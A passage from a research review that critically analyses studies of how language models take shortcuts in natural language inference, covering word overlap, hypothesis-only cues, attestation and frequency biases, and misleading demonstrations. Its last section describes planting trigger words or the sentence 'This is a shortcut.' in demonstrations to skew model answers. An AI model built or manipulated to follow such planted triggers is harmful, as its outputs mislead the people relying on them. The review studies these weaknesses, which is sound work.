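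*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests reasoning models on a related problem, understanding sentences with clauses nested inside one another. A model can answer questions about these sentences by working out their structure or by guessing from what is plausible. On the easy questions at the fourth of six levels of complexity, Claude's reasoning mode raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 93.4% on implausible sentences and from 87.0% to 97.4% on plausible ones, cutting the advantage of plausible sentences from 34 points to 4. Gemini and DeepSeek instead gained more on the plausible sentences, and even with reasoning, models got only about 60% of the hard questions right at high complexity. This is probably the closest available evidence on whether trained reasoning helps a model use sentence structure, but plausibility is a different shortcut from shared words.

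*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) compares models with reasoning switched on and off while keeping the weights the same, a design that would suit HANS well. With reasoning, 30 of 40 open models read "some" and "or" more literally; for example, they were less likely to take "some" to imply "not all". A stricter standard for what follows might also make models reject more of the false HANS hypotheses, but this result doesn't show that. The study also found a strong label bias in a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which accepted 86% to 100% of the inferences without reasoning.

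Other recent studies offer less direct evidence. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to reason, tended to do worse on datasets where the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. But these datasets also differ in sentence length and difficulty, and the comparison doesn't separate entailed pairs, where the overlap heuristic would help, from the rest, where it would hurt. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 210 premise-hypothesis pairs. The models rated how likely each hypothesis was given its premise, for example that crops perished after a drought. They rarely chose the middle of the scale, where people's answers often fell, but the study didn't vary how many words the sentences shared.

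Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that language models rely on pattern recognition for NLI and remain well short of human performance. The evidence in that part of the review comes from BERT and other fine-tuned encoders, and from prompted Llama 2 and Mistral models. It supports the conclusion for those models but, without new scores, doesn't establish it for the reasoning models of 2026, which may do much better on the same tests or may still have trouble with copied phrases.

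## Judging the hypothesis without the premise

A model that follows the overlap heuristic at least compares the hypothesis with the premise, but a model can also judge the hypothesis largely without the premise. In fine-tuned encoders, researchers traced this hypothesis-only behaviour to cues that a classifier can learn from thousands of labelled hypotheses. A prompted model may never have trained on such labels, so it is less clear what "hypothesis-only" means for it.

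The model may pick up a dataset's artifacts from the demonstrations, for example that hypotheses containing "never" tend to be labeled "contradiction". It may also answer "entailment" because it recalls from pretraining that the hypothesis is true, which is called attestation bias. Some researchers also use "hypothesis-only" for a test in which they delete the premise and count how many labels the model still guesses correctly. This test is easy to run, but a low score shows very little.

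### Deleting the premise

In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried the deletion test on a new dataset about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries. GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs, and native speakers checked and corrected them. In one pair, the premise is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that Dan bought a bedding item. The label is contradiction, because a Golden Pillow is a kind of durian. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

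| Test set | Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, regional languages | 87.2 | 23.6 |
| Normal, English | 86.8 | 20.9 |
| Hard, regional languages | 76.9 | 27.9 |
| Hard, English | 76.5 | 23.3 |

Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts because the scores without premises are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. But the low scores could also come from models answering "neutral" most of the time, which produces a very low F1. "Neutral" is a reasonable answer when the premise is missing. If the prompt doesn't mention the fruit stall, for example, nothing indicates whether Dan bought a bedding item.

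F1 combines precision (the share of a model's answers with a given label that are right) and recall (the share of the pairs with that label that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a balanced three-label test, always answering "neutral" gives that label a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 50%. The other two labels get 0, so the average F1 is 16.7%. Gemma's scores on the normal set, which is roughly balanced, lie between this figure and 33.3%. Gemma would be expected to score in this range if it answered "neutral" to most hypotheses and guessed at the rest, but only a count of its answers could confirm this.

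The hypotheses do contain cues that Gemma didn't use. Chomphooyod and colleagues also tried a rule that uses only hypothesis length, labeling the longest entailment, the medium ones contradiction and the shortest neutral. In English, the rule scored 39.0% on the normal set and 54.0% on the hard set, well above Gemma's 20.9% and 23.3%. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the 54.0% to the hard set's larger share of entailments.

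A dataset can have much stronger artifacts that a prompted model can't detect. In the hypotheses collected for *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A model that has never seen those labels can't infer that swimming goes with contradiction.

A low score also doesn't show that a model uses the premise when it has one. A model could answer "neutral" whenever the premise is missing, but judge mostly from the hypothesis whenever the prompt contains a premise, even an irrelevant one. Gemma's score of 87% with premises is much better evidence that it uses them than its score of 24% without them.

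A more informative test keeps a premise in the prompt but makes it useless. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, GPT-4o judged SNLI hypotheses against pictures that an image generator had made from the sentence "Something is happening". It got 45.5% of the easy hypotheses right and 37.0% of the hard ones, a gap of 8.5 points. The gap was 23.3 points for RoBERTa, which was given the same sentence as text. Each group had fewer than 300 hypotheses, so chance could account for a good part of GPT-4o's gap. GPT-4o also answered "contradiction" to most hypotheses, probably because a picture always shows specific things, so the setup doesn't fully remove the premise's influence.

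The study didn't test GPT-4o with the uninformative sentence as text. With the real premises as text, GPT-4o scored 96.3% on easy pairs and 85.6% on hard ones, but the gap doesn't necessarily come from the hypothesis.

In an older study, *Analysis and Mitigation of Dataset Artifacts in OpenAI GPT-3*, Ryu and Nakajima tried to find artifacts in GPT-3's answers to few-shot prompts, but the model never produced a valid label, however many examples they gave it. After they fine-tuned it on SNLI, it did well when given only the hypothesis, but this only repeats the result for trained classifiers.

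### Known facts and unrelated premises

The most thorough study of attestation bias is by McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They tested LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5. Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, pairs short sentences about two named things, such as "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice". They used 1,784 pairs in which entailment holds in only one direction, with half presented in that direction and half in reverse.

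McKenna and colleagues put four demonstrations with explanations in each prompt and offered three labels, two of which they later merged into non-entailment. They included demonstrations because LLaMA and PaLM did little better than guessing without them.

Each model first classified the hypothesis alone as "true", "unknown" or "false". The prompt had its own demonstrations: Google bought YouTube (true), Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees (unknown) and the sun rises from the west (false). If the model answered "true", the hypothesis counted as attested, meaning that the claim had probably appeared in the model's training text. This prompt also lacks a premise, but it was used to sort the hypotheses, not to test whether the model could guess their labels.

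Comparing the model's NLI answers for attested and unattested hypotheses isn't enough to show a bias. Attested hypotheses might simply follow from their premises more often. McKenna and colleagues therefore replaced the main phrase of each premise with a random one that suits the same kinds of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. Since two random phrases rarely entail each other, they counted every "entailment" answer as an error and compared the two error rates:

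ratio = P("entailment" | attested) / P("entailment" | not attested)

GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM.

McKenna and colleagues checked some random premises by hand and found that 9.6% did entail the hypothesis and another 3.8% were unclear. These accidental entailments could inflate the ratio if most of them had attested hypotheses, but they can't explain all of it. GPT-3.5's other reported scores imply that it labeled about three quarters of the hypotheses true. Even if all the accidental entailments were in that group and the model answered "entailment" to every one, removing them would lower its error rate there from 41.3% to about 33%, still 1.7 times the rate for unattested hypotheses.

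The premise still affects GPT-3.5's answers more than its memory of the hypothesis does. With the original premises, the model answered "entailment" for 77.6% of the attested hypotheses and 63.6% of the unattested ones. Switching to random premises lowers these figures by 36 and 45 points, while the difference between attested and unattested hypotheses under random premises is 22.5 points. McKenna and colleagues therefore go too far when they say in their summary that the model answers regardless of the premise.

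Even a moderate shift can matter in practice. For example, a model given a company's rulebook and asked whether employees can carry over holiday may answer "yes" because other companies commonly allow it, even though the rulebook doesn't mention it.

### Changing the names

If a model is recalling particular facts, changing the names should make those facts unavailable. "India exports rice" is well known, while "Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies" probably appears nowhere in the training text. But "exports tons of" entails "exports" whatever the names are. McKenna and colleagues made three new versions of each pair: one with placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y", one with names that are rare in news text, and one with names that are common there.

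Common names reduced recall on the entailed pairs from 92.3% to 55.3% for GPT-3.5, from 68.4% to 53.7% for LLaMA, and from 76.2% to 52.4% for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names work as indices to memorised statements, and that a model becomes less capable of new inferences about a name when it has been trained on more text about that name.

The second conclusion doesn't hold up well when non-entailed pairs count too. Because half of the pairs are entailments, accuracy on the other half follows from precision P and recall R:

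A_N = 1 − R × (1 − P) / P

The table gives the results of this calculation in per cent.

| Names in the pair | GPT-3.5, entailed | GPT-3.5, not entailed | GPT-3.5, mean | LLaMA, mean | PaLM, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 | 44.4 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 73.9 |
| Placeholders | 75.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| Rare names | 66.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Common names | 55.3 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 65.4 |

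GPT-3.5 lost 37 points on the entailed pairs and gained about 30 on the others, so its mean fell by only three. Changing the names mostly made it answer "entailment" less often. Attestation bias would produce this effect, because the original hypotheses are often known facts whether or not they follow from the premise. The models also got slightly worse at telling entailed pairs from the others, especially PaLM. But the means for common and rare names differ by at most about one point, so there is little evidence that familiarity with a name interferes with inference.

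A model may also reject more pairs with common names because it can tell that the sentences are false. In one of the new sentences, Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples, and a model was probably trained on enough text about Helsinki to judge that unlikely.

The effect was less consistent on RTE-1, an older dataset with longer and more varied sentences. GPT-3.5's recall fell from 96.5% to 80.5% with common names, but PaLM's fell by only 2 points and LLaMA's by 1.

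### Common and rare verbs

McKenna and colleagues also tested for a relative-frequency bias, a tendency to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise. This shortcut uses the premise only to compare how common the two expressions are. It often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement usually entails a more general one. For example, anyone who sprints also runs, and "run" is a more common verb than "sprint".

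They estimated how common each expression was from Google's counts of phrases in books, leaving out the names, and discarded the third of the pairs whose expressions differed least in frequency. To keep known facts from interfering, they used random premises and replaced the names with placeholders. The models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 times (LLaMA), 1.8 times (GPT-3.5) and 2.0 times (PaLM) as often when the hypothesis had the more common expression. The effect was weaker with the original names, possibly because the models could then rely on memory instead.

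Accidental entailments are a bigger problem for this test than for the attestation test. General statements follow from more premises than specific ones do, so random premises probably entail the hypotheses with common expressions more often. Some of the extra "entailment" answers may therefore be correct.

Frequency also predicts the correct label in Levy/Holt much better than memory does. By McKenna and colleagues' counts, it predicts the correct label in 972 (82%) of the 1,192 pairs with a clear difference in frequency. Memory, meaning whether the model takes the hypothesis to be true, does so in only 53% to 56% of all pairs, depending on the model. On RTE-1, frequency predicts the correct label just 54% of the time.

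### When memory gives the wrong answer

A bias can raise or lower a model's score, depending on whether it happens to agree with the labels. McKenna and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs and their reversals:

| Premise → hypothesis | Correct label | Is the hypothesis a known fact? | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube → Google owns YouTube | Entailment | Yes | Right |
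| Google owns YouTube → Google bought YouTube | Not entailment | Yes | Wrong |
| Apple owns Samsung → Apple bought Samsung | Not entailment | No | Right |
| Apple bought Samsung → Apple owns Samsung | Entailment | No | Wrong |

A buyer becomes an owner, but an owner may have acquired something in another way. This holds for Apple and Samsung as well as for Google and YouTube. A model that answers from memory accepts both Google pairs and rejects both Apple pairs, so it gets two of the four right without considering how buying relates to owning.

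McKenna and colleagues split the dataset in this way, using each model's own answers about which hypotheses were true. They then measured how well the model's confidence separated entailments from the rest. If the model chose its answer with probability p, its score for entailment was:

- 0.5 + 0.5p if the answer was "entailment"
- 0.5 − 0.5p if the answer was "neutral" or "contradiction"

Raising the threshold score for an entailment usually improves precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. Here it is rescaled so that random answers score 0% and perfect answers score 100%. The table shows the results, including those for which names were replaced with placeholders.

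| Model | Memory agrees with label | Memory opposes label | Agrees, placeholders | Opposes, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

GPT-3.5 falls from 85.0% to 10.8%, which is not far from random. This is a serious weakness on pairs like "Google owns YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube". But the split makes the effect of memory as large as possible, so the drop doesn't mean that the model has almost no ability to judge entailment. Answering from memory is always right in one half of the data and always wrong in the other, so even a moderate bias produces a wide gap. Across the whole dataset, memory would be right only 53% of the time for GPT-3.5, yet the model's mean accuracy is 68%, so it must also be using something else, such as the meaning of the verbs or how common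 they are.

The gap was smaller on RTE-1. GPT-3.5 fell from 84.6% to 47.5%, while PaLM fell only from 87.1% to 83.4%. On Levy/Holt, the frequency bias had a smaller effect than memory, and scores were about 10 points lower when frequency opposed the label.

McKenna and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-4, without demonstrations, and used a majority vote of the other three models to decide which hypotheses were attested. GPT-4's F1 was 85.1% when memory agreed with the label and 67.6% when it didn't. Always answering "entailment" would score 70.3% and 62.0% on those two groups, so GPT-4 beat that baseline by about 15 points on the first group and 6 on the second.

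### Where the bias comes from

McKenna and colleagues attribute both biases to pretraining, mainly because LLaMA and PaLM show them without any instruction tuning or human feedback. This establishes that tuning isn't necessary for either bias. GPT-3.5 had been through both kinds of tuning and had the highest ratio in the attestation test, so tuning doesn't reliably remove that bias either. The study didn't compare the same model before and after tuning, so tuning could still make the bias stronger or weaker.

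The demonstrations couldn't easily have taught attestation bias, although they are another possible source of it because all three models had them in the main tests. Two of the four demonstrations have a well-known fact as the hypothesis (Google owns YouTube, Google bought YouTube), and two have an unknown one about a man called John. Each pair contains one entailment and one non-entailment.

The examples are less neutral about frequency. Both entailments go from a more specific verb to a more general one, from buying to owning and from driving to the mall to going there, and both non-entailments go the other way. "Go" is also far more common than "drive". Entailment itself runs from specific to general, so the examples aren't wrong, but they may encourage a model to look for the more common verb. The evidence that the bias comes from pretraining is therefore weaker for frequency than for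 attestation.

Statements counted as "attested" may also not have been in the training text. McKenna and colleagues relied on the model's own answer rather than searching that text, which is private for some models and enormous for all of them. A model might label "Geysers are found in New Zealand" true because the sentence was in its training text, because related facts were, or because the sentence sounds plausible. The prompts could also have created a link between the two tasks, since "true" and "entailment" were both option A. Any wording that pushed a model towards A would then look like attestation bias.

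To check for such quirks, McKenna and colleagues split the pairs again by the majority vote of the three models. The gap between the two halves was 59 points for LLaMA, 47 for GPT-3.5 and 52 for PaLM. They take this as confirmation, and it does show that the effect isn't limited to one model's odd responses. But GPT-3.5's gap had been 74 points, so it shrank by more than a third. Either part of the original gap was a quirk of the prompt, or the vote is a worse measure of what GPT-3.5 itself has memorised.

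The results with changed names are better evidence for memory, because changing the names leaves the verbs and answer options the same. Pretraining seems to be the main source of attestation bias. Memory of exact sentences is harder to establish than a broader tendency to accept whatever the model would label true. McKenna and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar effect in abstract reasoning tests and compared it with human tendencies.

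### Attempts to reduce the bias

Replacing names with placeholders reduced the gap between the two halves from 57 to 18 points for LLaMA, from 74 to 48 for GPT-3.5 and from 48 to 12 for PaLM. Much of the reduction came from lower scores where memory had helped. On the 630 pairs that McKenna and colleagues had set aside for choosing prompts, placeholders raised LLaMA's rescaled AUC from 30.0% to 34.6% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 49.2% to 39.8% and PaLM's from 60.9% to 48.1%. Placeholders also increased the average effect of frequency from 10 to 16 points, presumably because the models had little information left except the verbs. They are more useful for measuring how much a model relies on memory than for improving its answers.

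McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the statements were hypothetical and that it should disregard whether they were true, but this hardly helped. With random premises, its error rate fell from 41.3% to 39.0% on attested hypotheses and from 18.8% to 17.6% on the others, so it was still 2.2 times as high on attested hypotheses. The instruction made the model slightly more cautious about both kinds of hypothesis. This result comes from one wording and one model, and a newer model might follow such an instruction better.

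Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, use the bias instead of suppressing it. A language model rewrites the premise as several statements of the same form that are known to be true, answers the entailment question for each, and combines the answers. To test whether "Apple bought Samsung" entails "Apple owns Samsung", the model might use "Google bought YouTube" and "Facebook bought Instagram" as alternative premises. The buyer owns the company in each case, so the model's memory supports the correct answer, entailment. To test whether owning entails buying, the alternatives might include "Google owns Chrome". Google developed Chrome itself, so the model's memory counts against "Google bought Chrome". Liu and colleagues found that this method improved overall results and reduced the effect of attestation but strengthened the frequency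 bias. It also requires several questions for each pair and depends on the model generating cases like Chrome.

A fourth approach is to fine-tune the model. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs in which the hypothesis is counterfactual but follows from the premise, so recalling facts does not help. They generated the pairs from entailment graphs, which link expressions to the expressions they entail. The untuned models, including Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, still showed attestation bias with random premises. After fine-tuning, they made fewer such errors and did better on the original datasets and on versions with different names.

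### Word frequency after fine-tuning

The same kind of fine-tuning seems to make models rely more on frequency. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) split Levy/Holt into items that fit a frequency pattern and items that don't. An entailment fits if the hypothesis has the more common verb, and a non-entailment fits if the premise does. They tested four open models with four demonstrations, before and after fine-tuning on the counterfactual pairs. The table gives AUC in per cent, apparently without the rescaling for chance, so the figures aren't comparable with those of McKenna and colleagues.

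| Model | Before, frequency agrees | Before, frequency opposes | After, frequency agrees | After, frequency opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

All four models did worse when frequency opposed the label, even before fine-tuning. This may be partly because those examples are harder. Entailment usually goes from a specific verb to a general one, and general verbs tend to be more common, so entailment from a common verb to a rarer one is less typical. In WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning, Cheng and colleagues found that general verbs such as "talk" were about three times as common on average as specific ones such as "whisper".

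Fine-tuning widened the gap for every model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it strengthens inference towards common verbs and weakens inference in the opposite direction, but the table supports only the first claim. Nearly all of the widening comes from better scores where frequency agrees with the label. Where frequency opposes the label, two models improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The models may have learned to use frequency, or to make the ordinary step from specific to general without learning the exceptions.

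Their results with standard datasets look more like evidence of a harmful shortcut. After fine-tuning on MNLI, Llama 3 8B scored 72.3% where frequency agrees with the correct label and 58.9% where it opposes it, both lower than before. DeepSeek gained less than a point on the first group and lost three points on the second. Yet frequency is only a weak cue in MNLI. By Cheng and colleagues' measure, the verbs in entailed hypotheses are only about 5% more common on average than those in their premises, whereas in the counterfactual pairs they are nearly six times as common.

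The wording of the question adds some doubt about these later scores. McKenna and colleagues offered "entailment" as an answer, while Cheng and colleagues asked whether a sentence such as "If Google owns YouTube, then Google bought YouTube" is true or false. Someone who knows that Google did buy YouTube could reasonably call that sentence true, and in classical logic an "if" sentence with a true second half is always true. According to one of the demonstrations, the intended answer is "false" because owning doesn't imply buying. A model that still answers "true" may be using a different but legitimate interpretation of the sentence.

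## Shortcuts taught by the examples in the prompt

Attestation bias comes mostly from pretraining, so it can affect a model's answers to any prompt. A model can also learn a new shortcut from the prompt if a surface feature of the demonstrations correlates with their labels. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) call shortcuts learned from the prompt "acquired" and those a model already has "instinctive". They list word overlap as acquired, which is only partly right, since Yuan and colleagues found word-overlap errors in models given no demonstrations.

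Demonstrations can teach a model a surface rule when all of them fit that rule. Ordinary samples from MNLI almost never all fit one, which probably explains why some experiments find a large effect and others find almost none.

### Examples that fit two rules

Suppose a prompt contains the first four pairs below with their labels, and nothing that explains what 1 and 0 mean.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Entailed? | All words in the premise? |
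|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse and the pilot sang. | The pilot sang. | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The girl bought a green hat. | The girl bought a hat. | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The farmer sold two horses. | The farmer is moving abroad. | 0 | No | No |
| A man is asleep on the train. | A man is reading a newspaper. | 0 | No | No |
| The chef thanked the waiter. | The waiter thanked the chef. | ? | No | Yes |
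| The baby is sleeping. | A child is asleep. | ? | Yes | No |

In the four demonstrations, the label 1 could mean either that the premise entails the hypothesis or that the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. These two rules give different labels for the last two pairs, so the model's answers there show which rule it is using. A test needs both kinds of pair, because a model that always answered 1 would seem to follow word overlap on the chef pair and entailment on the baby pair.

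Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts of this kind from real datasets. (Chenglei Si also led the 2022 study that compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned encoders.) For a rule *h* and a model's answers *f*, they measured the share of the *n* test items on which the two agree:

share(h) = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

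The two shares add up to 100% because there are only two labels and the two rules always disagree. Each rule predicts each label on half of the test items, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, and so does guessing. A model that scores 50% therefore may not be weighing the two rules equally. Similarly, a model that agrees with the overlap rule on 70% of the items could be following that rule on only 40% of them and guessing on the other 60%.

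### What GPT-3 took from ambiguous examples

For NLI, Si and colleagues used MNLI with the neutral and contradiction labels merged. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, in random order. They tested four kinds of surface rule against entailment: whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, whether the hypothesis is shorter than the premise, whether the hypothesis lacks a negation ("no", "not" or "n't"), and the pair's genre. They averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations and corrected the models' answers for label bias.

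The two models were davinci, a GPT-3 model trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also tuned on instructions. The figures below show the percentage of test pairs on which each model's answer matched the entailment rule.

| Rival surface rule | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Length | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| Negation | 58.1 | 65.3 |

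Davinci clearly follows genre, and it follows overlap on about 70% of the pairs. It follows length on close to 50%, and it follows entailment slightly more often than negation. Si and colleagues say that it generally follows the surface rule on sentence-pair tasks. For NLI, only the genre and overlap results support this, and their NLI average of 31.9% counts genre twice because they tested two pairs of genres.

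Text-davinci-002 prefers entailment in every comparison, though it chooses overlap more often than any other competing feature. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed it to similar tasks. That is plausible, but the two models also had different pretraining data. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, code-davinci-002, the untuned model behind text-davinci-002, already distinguished entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs fairly well. A good part of the difference could therefore come from pretraining.

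Davinci also probably doesn't "prefer" overlap in any strong sense. If it can't work out entailment, overlap is the only one of the two rules it can apply. Si and colleagues ruled out the surface rule by replacing half of the examples with pairs on which the rules disagree, labelled by entailment, so that the surface rule was right on only half of the prompt. Davinci's agreement with entailment rose from 30.5% to 54.9% when the surface rule was overlap and from 11.5% to 53.4% when it was genre. Davinci stopped using the surface rule but ended up close to chance, which suggests that it had no other rule it could apply. Under the same change, text-davinci-002 rose from 60.8% to 73.1% when the surface rule was overlap.

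Si and colleagues say that their overlap test used the definition of overlap from HANS and 1,200 test pairs, half of which would have to be non-entailments with complete overlap. McCoy and colleagues found only 261 such pairs in all of MNLI's training data, so the test must have used a looser definition, repeated pairs or a smaller set. A looser definition would make the result less comparable with scores on HANS.

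### Telling the model which rule to use

Besides changing the examples, Si and colleagues tried three ways of hinting at the intended rule: replacing 1 and 0 with meaningful labels (the question "Entailed?" with "yes" or "no"), putting an instruction at the top of the prompt, and adding a fixed explanation before each label. The next table shows how often the models then followed entailment. The averages cover all the surface rules, with genre again counted twice.

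| Change to the prompt | davinci, against overlap | davinci, average | text-davinci-002, against overlap | text-davinci-002, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 31.9 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| Meaningful labels | 29.4 | 38.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| Instruction | 37.9 | 33.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| Explanations | 44.5 | 37.0 | 66.4 | 74.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | 54.9 | 53.2 | 73.1 | 77.5 |

Of these methods, a plain instruction worked best on average for text-davinci-002, better than eight examples that contradict the surface rule. It had almost no effect on davinci, which is unsurprising because davinci was not trained to follow instructions. For the overlap shortcut, however, disambiguating examples helped both models most.

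Si and colleagues also tried to push the models the other way, towards the surface rule. Using genre names as labels raised the share of pairs on which text-davinci-002 followed genre from 34.1% to 96.6%. The model was much harder to steer towards word overlap. An instruction to check whether all the words of the second sentence appear in the first slightly lowered its agreement with that rule, from 39.2% to 35.4%. Explanations raised it to 42.3% and disambiguating examples to 51.9%.

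Si and colleagues suspect that overlap is hard for these models to recognise. If so, text-davinci-002 may be less prone to the strict overlap rule partly because it can't check overlap reliably. A vaguer sense that two sentences are alike would be easier to use, and could still mislead the model on a pair like the chef and the waiter. Davinci's result also suggests that overlap is hard to recognise, because explanations that named overlap as the reason for each label moved its agreement with overlap from 69.5% to exactly 50.0%, as if it had started to give every pair the same label.

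### Constructions that always carry one label

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a narrower shortcut into the prompt's examples in *DecodingTrust*, a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took six constructions from HANS that occur in both entailed and non-entailed pairs. In one, a clause follows a verb such as "knew" or "believed". "The professors knew that the students ran" entails that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't entail that the tourists shouted.

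Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Eight were HANS pairs with the chosen construction, all with the same label, and the other eight were SNLI pairs with the opposite label. For example, a prompt might contain eight non-entailed "believed that" pairs and eight entailed pairs about photos. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs with that construction, and repeated this with five samples of demonstrations.

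A model that learned "this construction means non-entailment" would get every non-entailed pair right and every entailed pair wrong. Its overall accuracy would be 50% and the gap between the two labels 100 points. These are the gaps that Wang and colleagues found, in points:

| Construction | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, all entailed | GPT-3.5, none entailed | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, all entailed | GPT-4, none entailed |
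|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative clause, words rearranged | 16 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative clause, words copied | 10 | 23 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 16 | 11 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause under a verb | 81 | 86 | 30 | 84 | 66 | 98 |
| Adverb | 85 | 92 | 39 | 29 | 39 | 5 |

("All entailed" and "none entailed" describe the eight demonstrations with the construction.)

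For most constructions, GPT-4 didn't use the shortcut. On copied relative clauses, such as "The artists that supported the senators shouted" with "The senators shouted", its accuracy rose from 95% without examples to 100% with eight non-entailed ones, and on prepositional phrases it rose from 96% to 100%. The prompt also allowed an even cruder shortcut, because all the template sentences about lawyers and senators had one label and all the photo captions had the other. GPT-4 evidently didn't use that either, which makes these results stronger evidence.

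The clause under a verb is the main exception. With eight non-entailed examples, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% and the gap between the two labels was 98 points. Because the test is balanced, its accuracy on each label is 51% plus or minus half the gap, or about 100% on one and 2% on the other. Wang and colleagues describe these predictions as totally biased. Since all the examples were non-entailments, the model was presumably answering "non-entailment" for nearly every pair.

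But even without examples, GPT-4 scored about 100% on one label for this construction and 16% on the other, a gap of 84 points and an overall accuracy of 58%. Wang and colleagues report the size of the gap but not its direction, so the examples might have reversed the model's answers or only slightly strengthened an existing tendency. A reversal seems more likely. In Yuan and colleagues' tests without examples, GPT-4 accepted at least 91% of the entailed constituent pairs. Clauses under a verb make up a fifth of those pairs, so if GPT-4 had accepted only 16% of these clauses, its total couldn't have been above 83%. Assuming that the prompts and model versions were comparable, eight examples turned GPT-4 from accepting nearly every such clause to rejecting nearly every one, while its accuracy changed by only seven points.

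The same kind of examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on clauses under a verb from 59% to 78% and shrank the gap from 81 to 30 points. GPT-3.5 probably accepted nearly all these clauses at first, so the eight examples of rejection reduced this bias without reversing it.

Models may be especially easy to mislead about verbs and adverbs because the label depends on a single word. "Clearly the author encouraged the actors" entails that the author encouraged the actors, but "Hopefully the presidents introduced the doctors" doesn't entail that the presidents introduced the doctors. A prompt whose examples contain only non-entailing verbs or adverbs doesn't show that others behave differently. With the passive, the model can compare who did what in both sentences, whatever the verb is.

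Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mislead GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, which is true in most rows of their results. They also list the passive among the constructions that mislead both models, but they count any drop from the accuracy without demonstrations, however small. With demonstrations of non-entailed passives, GPT-4's accuracy still rounded to 100% and GPT-3.5's was 95%. They did not test the models with 16 ordinary demonstrations, so some of the changes could come from simply having demonstrations in the prompt.

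### Planted triggers and larger models

A trigger is a word or sentence irrelevant to the task that an experimenter adds to every demonstration that has a particular label. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added either a common word or "This is a shortcut." to the end of these demonstrations. They put the same trigger into test items with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell. The tasks were classifying sentiment, detecting offensive language, and picking names or dates out of a sentence. They left out NLI because models did poorly on it with prompts alone.

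Most prompts had only four demonstrations, yet the trigger sentence lowered OPT-13B's accuracy from 96.0% to 62.3% on one set of film reviews. Odd text alone doesn't explain the fall, because the trigger changed accuracy by less than five points when it was only in the demonstrations and by less than four when it was only in the test items. In prompts with eight demonstrations, adding the trigger to one was enough to lower accuracy, and lowered it more than adding it to four.

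Tang and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on triggers. The averages across their four classification datasets, calculated from their results for each dataset, give this only limited support. The figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Trigger word | Trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
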